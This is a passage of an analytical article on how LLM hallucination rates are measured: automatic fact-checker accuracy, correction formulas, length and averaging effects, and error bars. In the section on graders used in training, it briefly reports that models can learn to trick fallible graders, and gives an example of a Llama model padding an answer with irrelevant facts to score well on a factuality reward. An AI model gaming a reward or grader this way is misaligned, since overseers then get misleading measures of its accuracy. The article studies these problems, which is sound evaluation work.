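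However, the change might not be proportional to the rate. If an extractor misreports a fixed share of claims, it could add as many percentage points to a rate of 1% as to a rate of 40%. Repeating Wanner and colleagues' experiment on answers from current models would show whether the change is closer to proportional or constant.

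## How accurate are the automatic fact-checkers?

Automatic graders agree with human checkers on roughly 70% to 90% of claims, and the few studies that measure missed errors suggest that good graders miss about 20% to 25% of false claims. Graders this accurate can separate models whose hallucination rates differ by tens of percentage points, but they can't show whether a model with a published rate of 1% makes errors in 0.5% of its claims or in 2%.

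### Human checks of SAFE and OpenAI's grader

The LongFact paper compared SAFE's verdicts with human ratings of 16,011 claims. According to The Decoder, SAFE gave the same verdict as the human raters on 72% of them. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76 cases, the raters were right in 19, and both were wrong in five. SAFE ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's graders.

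The paper called this "superhuman rating performance". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of AI hype, objected in VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* that "superhuman" may only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". The researchers attribute the result to SAFE's systematic retrieval of information, while people often rely on memory or subjective judgment. This doesn't answer Marcus's objection, because a professional fact-checker would also search systematically.

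The comparison may also have been uneven. The human ratings came from an earlier dataset, apparently FActScore's biographies, whose annotators could use only Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. When Zhao and colleagues gave three annotators full internet access, SAFE matched their majority verdict on 84% of claims. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, which runs one search per claim instead of five, matched it on 89%.

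OpenAI used an automatic grader to check GPT-5's claims on ChatGPT-style prompts, and people agreed with 75% of the grader's verdicts. From the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than people did. OpenAI doesn't report how many claims people judged, or how often the grader was right when they disagreed with it.

OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, because people also make many mistakes when they check difficult claims. In *DeepFact*, PhD-level specialists judged statements from research reports in their own fields. On hidden test statements, most of which contained a planted error, they were right 60.8% of the time. This rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the evidence that successive automatic graders found. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that automatic graders with search tools matched its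 reference labels for long factual answers better than human annotators did.

Rechecking only the claims where a grader and human labelers disagree overstates the grader's accuracy. *DeepFact*'s checker agreed with 82% of the labels in an older dataset, and the researchers raised its estimated accuracy to 93% after rechecking the disagreements. A recheck like this can only raise the score, because it misses the claims that the grader and the people both got wrong. The checks of SAFE and of OpenAI's grader have the same limitation.

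### Why raw agreement says little

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 10 are false, and three graders check them.

| | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims caught | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 0 of 990 | 5 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
| Correct verdicts | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Measured hallucination rate | 0% | 1.2% | 3.9% |

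Grader A marks every claim true and is still right 99% of the time. Grader C catches the most errors, but its reported error rate is almost four times the true rate. The first two rows of the table are much more informative than the third. Expressed as shares, these two rows are usually written as s, the share of false claims the grader catches, and f, the share of true claims it wrongly flags.

Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators gave the same verdict on 73% of claims in the arts and humanities, but kappa was only 0.06. Raters who guessed at random, using each label as often as these annotators did, would have agreed about 71% of the time.

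OpenAI's 75% agreement rate has a different problem, because it is too low for a random sample of claims. If the grader and the people both choose between true and false, they can disagree only on claims that at least one of them flagged as false. So for 25% disagreement, the share of claims the grader flagged and the share the people flagged must add up to at least 25%. But the grader flagged only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.9% of GPT-4o's, and it seems to have found more errors than the people did. So probably either the sample included extra claims that the grader had flagged, or the people could answer "unsure". In either case, we can't work out s or f from the 75%.

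### Measured misses and false alarms

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) tested its grader, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, which labels specific details such as names, dates and citations. The researchers had a language model rewrite Wikipedia passages and plant 904 errors in 100 of the resulting texts. The grader caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the details it picked out from unaltered text. The researchers think real hallucinations may be harder to check, since Wikipedia facts are easy to look up.

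*DeepFact* gives the accuracy, precision and recall of several graders on sentences from research reports. The table shows f from the recall figures and an estimate of s calculated from all three measures.

| Grader | Material | False claims caught (s) | True claims wrongly flagged (f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | rewritten Wikipedia text | 81% | 16% |
| SAFE with GPT-4.1 | research reports | about 80% | 59% |
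| *DeepFact*'s checker with GPT-4.1 | research reports | about 75% | 12% |
| *DeepFact*'s checker with GPT-5 | research reports | about 80% | 8% |

Claims that a grader could neither confirm nor refute count as flagged here. For the research reports, "false" also includes statements that the experts found inconclusive. SAFE did badly because it uses only search snippets, and a single snippet rarely confirms a research finding.

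These values of f are all too high for OpenAI's tests on public prompts. There, o3 flagged 0.6% to 1.0% of claims from the larger GPT-5 models with browsing on, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 1% of their true claims. Those claims were probably easier to check, and o3 could also answer "unsure", which apparently didn't count as an error. But false claims marked "unsure" weren't counted either, so o3 could have caught a smaller share of false claims than the graders in the table.

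*VERISCORE*, which counts unsettled claims as errors, tends instead to reject claims that are supported. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two researchers labeled 300 claims, split evenly between those *VERISCORE* had accepted and those it had rejected. Where the researchers agreed with each other, *VERISCORE* was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It had rejected about 56% of the claims in biographies by an untrained Llama model. If the same accuracy rates hold for those biographies, the share of claims without support was closer to 38%.

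A fact-checker's accuracy on the same material can vary widely with its procedure, underlying model and prompt. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, accuracy on *DeepFact*'s sentences ranged from 52.5% for *VERISCORE*'s procedure to 83.4% for *DeepFact*'s own. With *DeepFact*'s procedure, it ranged from 72.5% for a small Qwen model to 87.2% for GPT-5. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* had GPT-4o pick the more factual of two long answers. GPT-4o's agreement with the reference labels rose from 63% to 78% when only the prompt and the method of reading its verdict changed.

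### Correcting a measured rate

If s and f are known, the measured rate can be corrected. Let p be the true share of false claims and m the share that the grader flags. The flagged claims consist of false claims that the grader caught and true claims that it wrongly flagged:

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

The formula works if s is larger than f, meaning that the grader does better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. The next table applies the formula to a measured rate of 1%.

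| True claims wrongly flagged (f) | True rate if s = 50% | True rate if s = 70% | True rate if s = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the measured hallucination rate is 1% and the grader wrongly flags one claim in 200, correcting for those false alarms halves the estimate. False alarms at that rate hardly matter when the measured rate is 40%. If the grader catches 70% of false claims, the true rate is then about 57% whether it wrongly flags none of the correct claims or 1% of them, so almost all of the correction comes from errors the grader missed.

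*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same correction for accuracy scores and shows when uncorrected scores are too high or too low. In terms of error rates, the measured rate is too high when the true rate p is below f ÷ (1 − s + f), and too low when p is above it. With s at 70% and f at 0.5%, this threshold is 1.6%, so the grader would make a model with a lower true error rate look slightly worse than it is, and a model with a higher one look better.

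Lee and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from claims that people have also labeled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the final margin of error. This takes a lot of labeling when the measured hallucination rate is near 1%. If the false-alarm rate f is about 0.5%, estimating it to within 0.1 points takes about 19,000 true claims. Annotators for *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual hallucination benchmark, labeled roughly 350 claims an hour, so the work would take about 55 hours even at that fast pace. If people checked only 300 true claims and found no false alarms, f could still be as high as 1%, which is enough to explain the whole measured rate.

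A cheaper approach is to have people recheck only the claims that the grader flagged. If v is the share of flags that are right, then v × m is the share of all claims that are false and caught, so:

p = v × m ÷ s

If an automatic fact-checker flags 1% of the 20,000 claims in a test as false, there are only 200 flags to check. If 60% of those flags were right and the fact-checker caught 70% of all false claims, the true rate would be about 0.9%. The share of false claims caught still has to be estimated, which a developer could do by adding known errors to the test and counting how many are flagged.

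### Comparing models near 1%

If s and f are the same for two models, the grader's mistakes don't change which one looks better. The false alarms cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other, and the gap only shrinks:

m₁ − m₂ = (s − f) × (p₁ − p₂)

Ratios between models' hallucination rates are less stable when the grader makes mistakes. On the FActScore prompts with browsing on, the measured rate was 5.7% for o3 and 1.0% for gpt-5-thinking, so o3's rate was about six times as high. If o3, which was also the grader, wrongly flagged 0.5% of true claims from both models, its real rate would be about ten times as high as gpt-5-thinking's.

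But s and f may differ between models. The grader may reject more true claims if a model includes more obscure details, and miss more errors if they are subtle. In SpaceXAI's test, the measured rate was 0.98% for Grok 4.5 and 1.14% for GPT-5.5. If there were no false alarms and the grader caught 70% of Grok 4.5's errors but 81% of GPT-5.5's, both models would have a true rate of about 1.4%.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying the same correction to two models can make the comparison between them worse. On one set of biology questions, a shared correction ranked the less accurate model first with high confidence. The problem is greatest when s − f is small, because the correction formula divides by it. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each model before trusting a shared correction.

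### What the grader can look up

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked the same biography claims against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. For the untrained Llama model, the average share of supported claims per biography fell from 35% with web search to 14% with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. Two of the trained models also moved from slightly below the untrained one to above it. Part of the drop may be because the Wikipedia copy dated from 2023 and a simple search picked out the passages.

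A fact-checker that relies on an old copy of Wikipedia will mark correct but recent facts as unsupported. If a model says that someone became a minister in 2025, for example, a 2023 copy will contain no evidence for it. A fact-checker that searches the open web can make the opposite error and accept a claim that is no longer true because an outdated page supports it.

Graders may also fill gaps in the evidence with information from their own training. Bang and colleagues limited their grader to Wikipedia, as an approximation of models' training data, and annotated 500 claims by hand to check it. In 6.8% of cases, the search failed to find the right passage but the verdict was still correct, possibly because the grader had learned the answer in training.

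When a grader works from supplied documents, the quality of its verdicts depends on who chose the documents. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that the fact-checking organization PolitiFact had rated. The models struggled to predict the ratings, but curated evidence could help.

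An automatic grader can look more accurate than it is when the people checking it rely on the same evidence. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* reports that VERISCORE agreed with people more often than a competing method did, but cautions that this may be because the people mainly used VERISCORE's own search results as their reference.

### Checking claims in batches

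OpenAI's public-prompt grader checks ten claims at a time. *DeepFact* suggests checking claims in groups could lower measured hallucination rates. When its checker handled related statements in groups of ten instead of one by one, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. The share of true statements it wrongly flagged stayed at 11% to 12%, so nearly all the drop came from false statements it missed. By the same calculation as before, the share of false statements it caught fell from about 75% to about 56%.

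If the checker raises few false alarms, a drop of that size would cut a measured rate by about a quarter even if the answers stayed the same. The effect on OpenAI's test may be smaller because o3 can run up to three searches for every claim in a batch. In *DeepFact*, the statements in a group share one search effort, which lowers the cost per statement from $1.16 to $0.21.

### Graders related to the tested model

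OpenAI used o3 to grade both itself and the GPT-5 models. Oukelmoun and colleagues list self-preference, models' tendency to favor their own output, among the risks of using language models as graders, but they don't measure it.

The published results give little sign that graders strongly favor their own answers or those of models from the same company. With browsing off, o3 marked 24.2% of its own claims in FActScore biographies false. With browsing on, it marked a smaller share of claims false for o4-mini and all three GPT-5 models than for itself. In HalluHard, the grader was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average hallucination rate with browsing on. These results don't rule out a mild preference, which could matter when rates differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point.

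Fiedler's study includes a grader from the same family as one of the tested models. The table shows s − f for answers to exam questions. A value of 1 means the grader separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

| Subject | Grader | Gemma 3 answers | Qwen 2.5 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Math | Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
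| Math | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |

In biology, the Gemma grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. But Mistral Large, which is unrelated to either, had a similar gap, so something about Gemma's answers explains the gap better than a shared model family does. These figures combine missed errors and false alarms, so they can't show whether the Gemma grader was lenient.

Shared mistakes may be a bigger concern than favoritism. A grader trained on data similar to that of the model it checks can learn the same false statement, and may then accept it without a thorough search for contrary evidence. Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 2%, and the grader catches 70% of the errors from an unrelated model but only 50% of those from a related one. If the grader never flags a correct statement, the measured rates would be 1.4% for the unrelated model and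 1.0% for the related one.

### Graders used in training

A developer can use a grader's verdicts as a training reward, so that the model learns to make fewer claims the grader rejects. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way to reduce sycophancy, or flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. It doesn't say whether it also used o3 or a similar grader to train GPT-5 to be factually accurate. In its section on deception, OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach models to trick "fallible graders".

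Training a model against a grader can lower the measured hallucination rate by a much larger factor than the true rate, even if the model never learns to trick the grader. Suppose 5% of a model's claims are false and the grader catches 70% of them, for a measured rate of 3.5%. If training removes nine tenths of the errors the grader can catch and none of the others, the measured rate falls tenfold, to 0.35%, but the true rate falls only to 1.85%. The grader now catches only about a fifth of the remaining errors, so a correction that still assumed it caught 70% would give too low an estimate of the true rate, 0.5%.

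The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* has a relevance term to discourage irrelevant facts, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that the term made little difference because it adds at most 0.1. In a training run without the term, a Llama model said it had no information about the garden designer Diego Suarez and listed general facts about garden designers. The factuality part of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1.

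The example shows that irrelevant facts increase the reward, but it doesn't show that training made them more common. Such facts appeared in 36% of this model's biographies, compared with up to 46% of those written by models trained with other methods. The training run was also about a tenth as long as the original, so the model had less time to learn to exploit the reward.

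## How do answer length and averaging change the rate?

A model can lower its claim-level hallucination rate by stating fewer facts, choosing safer ones or declining hard questions, even if its knowledge hasn't improved. The rate also depends on whether the tester gives equal weight to every claim or to every answer. With only 100 answers, a measured rate of 1% is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 1.7%.

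### Saying less

In the automatic FActScore test of 2023, Min and colleagues found that Wikipedia supported about 40% of the claims in biographies by two small open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. Alpaca averaged 17.4 claims per biography and Vicuna 45.6. So although the two models had similar claim-level rates, an average Vicuna biography had about 27 unsupported claims and 18 supported ones, compared with 10 and 7 for Alpaca.

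A model can also replace a risky claim with a safe one. "Born in the 1940s" is harder to get wrong than an exact birth date, and each counts as one claim.

Declining hard questions can have a larger effect. Suppose a model gets 1% of claims wrong in 80 biographies of famous people and 20% wrong in 20 biographies of obscure people. If all the biographies are equally long, its overall rate is 4.8%. If it declines to write 15 of the obscure ones and the tester leaves those out, the rate falls to 2.1%. Declining may well be the right choice, but the lower rate doesn't mean the model writes biographies more accurately than before.

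Short answers can still be inaccurate. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) describes one version of a model that was trained to prefer the shortest of several answers. It made very few claims and still had poor precision on FActScore. FActScore's penalty for answers with few claims may explain some of this, if the researchers applied it.

### Do longer answers have a higher error rate?

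Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of the 183 people in FActScore and descriptions of 140 LongFact topics, such as the Hendra virus. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words, and counted a claim as an error if neither Wikipedia nor a Google search supported it.

For biographies, the error rate rose from 5.5% at 100 words to 7.8% at 200 and 9.5% at 500. For the other topics, it rose from 1.9% at 100 words to 3.1% at 500. If the number of claims per word stayed the same, the extra 400 words of a 500-word biography had an error rate of about 10.5%, nearly twice that of a 100-word biography.

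This result comes from only one model, and some of the increase could be false alarms if the automatic checker more often fails to find support for the obscure details in long answers.

Min and colleagues had already found that claims late in a biography are less accurate than early ones. They suggested that this happens because models state the best-known facts first and because early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors lead to later ones by planting mistakes in the first sentence of each biography, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, and having GPT-4o continue from there. The planted mistakes lowered the first sentence's accuracy from 97.1% to 83.0%, but the rest of the biography was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%). A claim was slightly more likely to be wrong if the one just before it was wrong (a correlation of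 about 0.1), but the effect disappeared after that.

The amount of preceding text didn't affect accuracy much either. A 200-word section on someone's career was 92.5% accurate when it followed a short section on their early life and 92.3% accurate when that earlier section was about 400 words.

Splitting an answer between two topics raised the share of supported claims. When GPT-4o wrote 400 words on either a person's early life or their personal life, 82.5% of its claims had support, compared with 85.4% when it wrote 200 words on each. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it knows well and fills the remaining space with doubtful ones. One of their examples fits this explanation less well, because the longer answer got a fact wrong that the model had stated differently in the shorter one. The 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly gives 2009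 as the year he became a chief justice, while the 100-word version gives 2010.

These results concern a single answer. In HalluHard's conversations, models did repeat some false references from their own earlier answers.

### Correcting for length

FActScore's penalty applies only to answers with ten claims or fewer, so it doesn't distinguish a biography of 15 claims from one of 60. F1@K combines precision with the number of supported claims up to a target K, and it gives credit for additional facts over a wider range. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) describes K as the number of supported facts beyond which a user no longer cares about recall. That number depends on the user, since someone checking what a medicine is for may want five facts and a student writing an essay may want 60.

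In *VERISCORE*, K depends on how much the tested models write. An answer with 20 claims, all supported, gets a perfect score if K is 20. If the other models write longer answers and K rises to 40, the same answer scores 0.67.

*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* avoids the problem by giving the model a list of claims to include. Recall is then the share of those claims that appear in the answer. This works only when the user supplies the material.

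A simpler remedy is to publish the number of correct claims next to the rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 on ChatGPT-style prompts. Readers can then see whether a model became more accurate by saying less, though they still can't tell whether the user wanted the facts it left out.

A tester could also estimate the effect of length and subtract it, as OpenAI does for HealthBench scores. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings and now deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. GPT-5.1, whose answers averaged 4,222 characters, had the highest unadjusted score of the five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 (64.2) and the lowest adjusted score (50.9).

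*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports a similar adjustment, which researchers made after asking two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. They caution that such instructions change an answer's content as well as its length. The same method could work for hallucination rates if researchers tested each model at several lengths and compared the models at the same length.

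### From claims to whole answers

Many answers can contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* says in a note that error rates are far lower for claims than for responses because most responses contain many claims.

If each claim is wrong with probability p, it is right with probability 1 − p. If errors are independent, all n claims in an answer are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

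chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Claim-level rate | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

To keep errors out of 95% of its 30-claim answers, a model would need a claim-level rate of about 0.17%.

Errors aren't independent, however. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get ten claims wrong in one biography, and an extractor may turn one wrong year into two false claims. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers of 30 claims each and 1% of the claims are wrong, which makes 300 errors. The share of faulty answers depends on how those errors are distributed:

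| Distribution of the 300 errors | Answers with an error |
| --- | --- |
| one in each faulty answer | 30% |
| independent | about 26% |
| three in each faulty answer | 10% |
| ten in each faulty answer | 3% |

The formula therefore gives a rough estimate that is usually too high. Testers who want a response-level rate have to count faulty responses directly.

It also doesn't apply when only major errors count. If a share q of errors is major, the chance of at least one major error is 1 − (1 − qp)ⁿ, again assuming independence. Under this formula, OpenAI's GPT-5 figures for ChatGPT-style prompts imply that q is roughly 15% for gpt-5-thinking, which has a response-level rate of 4.8%, and 19% to 23% for gpt-5-main, o3 and GPT-4o. So gpt-5-thinking's errors may have been milder as well as rarer, though its major errors could instead have been more concentrated in a few answers.

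OpenAI reported a 23% improvement for GPT-5.5's claims but only 3% fewer responses with an error, because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response. The formula can also show this effect. Suppose GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per response and got 10% of them wrong. With independent errors, 65% of its responses would contain an error. If GPT-5.5 got 7.7% of its claims wrong, it would need to make about 12.5 claims per response for the share of responses with an error to fall by only 3%, to 63%.

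An increase of about a quarter in the number of claims is therefore enough to explain the gap. The increase needed is similar for lower starting rates, and smaller if nearly all responses already contained an error.

### Pooling claims or averaging answers

Suppose one answer has 4 claims, 2 of them wrong, and another has 36 claims, all correct.

- Pooling all the claims gives 2 errors in 40, or 5%.
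- Averaging the two answers' rates, 50% and 0%, gives 25%.

Both calculations are correct. The pooled rate is the chance that a claim drawn at random from all the answers is wrong, so long answers count for more. The averaged rate is the chance that a claim is wrong if one first picks an answer at random and then picks a claim at random from that answer.

Averaging the error rates of individual answers gives a higher rate than pooling all their claims when the shorter answers are less accurate, for example when a model writes two sentences about an obscure person and gets one wrong. Pooling gives the higher rate when the longer answers are less accurate. If an answer with 4 claims had no errors and one with 36 claims had 9, the pooled rate would be 22.5% and the average 12.5%.

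FActScore scores each answer and then averages the scores, as xAI did for Grok 4.1. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* does the same for precision, recall and F1@K. OpenAI appears to pool the claims from all answers and calculate a single rate. HalluHard samples five claims from each answer, which makes the two methods nearly equivalent. A developer could publish both rates with almost no extra work, since they use the same verdicts, and a large gap between them would show that accuracy varies with answer length.

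### Sampling error

A test with 100 answers of 30 claims each has 3,000 claims. If they were independent, a measured rate of 1% would have a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 3,000), or 0.18 percentage points. But claims in the same answer share a subject, and often a source, so 30 claims from one answer carry less information than 30 from different answers. The usual correction is:

effective number of claims = total claims ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

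Here m is the number of claims per answer, and r is the within-answer correlation of errors, which is 0 if errors are unrelated and 1 if every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong. If m is 30 and r is 0.1, the denominator is 3.9. The 3,000 claims then provide as much information as about 770 independent ones, and the standard error is 0.36 points instead of 0.18.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues' correlation of about 0.1 is a different quantity. They subtracted each answer's own error rate before comparing neighboring claims, and that subtraction removes the differences between answers that matter here.

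Longer answers add little precision. At this correlation, 100 answers of any length give no more precision than 1,000 independent claims. Checking 3 claims in each of 1,000 answers would still take 3,000 verdicts, but it would give the precision of 2,500 independent claims and reduce the standard error to 0.20 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in tests where several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. Accounting for this grouping multiplied the standard error by 1.1 in one test and by 3.05 in another. Miller recommends publishing the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error. For long answers, these would be the number of claims, the number of answers and a standard error that accounts for the grouping of claims by answer.

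Miller also recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt when both answered the same prompts. Suppose each model's rate has a standard error of 0.36 points. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the rates must differ by about 1.0 point to be statistically significant. If the results on the same prompts have a correlation of 0.5, a difference of 0.7 points is enough. Even this lower threshold is far larger than the 0.1-point gap between gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini on LongFact-Concepts.

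Developers seldom publish the numbers needed for these calculations. xAI gave the number of biographies for Grok 4.1 (500) but not the number of claims. OpenAI gave the number of correct claims per answer for GPT-5's ChatGPT-style test but not the number of answers. It gave no answer counts, claim counts or intervals in its hallucination sections for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the August 2026 card, it called GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement statistically significant but again gave no counts.

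OpenAI does give such details for other tests. The GPT-6 Astra card gives 95% intervals for attempts to bypass the model's safety training, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses a paired significance test for disallowed content. Omitting error bars is widespread, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces free software for calculating them.

Independent researchers tend to publish more; HalluHard's counts, for example, are public. With five claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, its standard errors would be about 18% larger than if the claims were independent. They could be larger still because each conversation contains three answers, which may share errors.

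### Serious and trivial errors

A wrong drug dose and a wrong middle name each count as one false claim. If one model makes four trivial mistakes in 100 claims and another makes only one mistake in 100, a wrong dose, their rates are 4% and 1%, although the second model is more dangerous to rely on.

Weights could reverse that order. If a serious error counts ten times as much as a trivial one, the first model has 4 penalty points and the second has 10. Choosing the weights is difficult because they depend on how the answer is used. A wrong middle name hardly matters in a short biography, but it can matter a great deal in a background check. OpenAI's count of responses with a major error is a simple form of weighting that gives minor errors no weight. Without a definition of "major", outsiders can't apply the same standard.

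Omissions can also do harm, and a claim-level rate ignores them. An answer about a medicine can have a rate of 0% and leave out a dangerous interaction. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) introduces GAMUT, a test that checks each answer against a list of wanted content in three tiers of importance. For each item, a grader decides whether the answer meets it (M), partially meets it (P), misses it (S) or contradicts it (C). The score for a tier is:

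(M + λP + μC) ÷ (M + P + S + |μ|C)

λ is between 0 and 1 and gives partial credit, for example for naming the right genus but not the species. μ is negative, so contradicting an item costs more than leaving it out. With μ at −1, an answer that meets seven items and misses three scores 0.7, while one that meets seven and contradicts three scores 0.4. The overall score is a weighted average of the tiers, and covering the most important tier alone earns roughly a pass.

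GAMUT's checklist accounts for both importance and omission, but someone has to decide what belongs on it. A false statement about something not on the list also doesn't seem to lower the score, so the score can't replace a claim-level rate.

OpenAI partly accounts for the severity of errors by including a set of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. But answers to those prompts also contain claims that would be harmless if wrong, and the claim-level rate counts a wrong drug approval date the same as a wrong dose.
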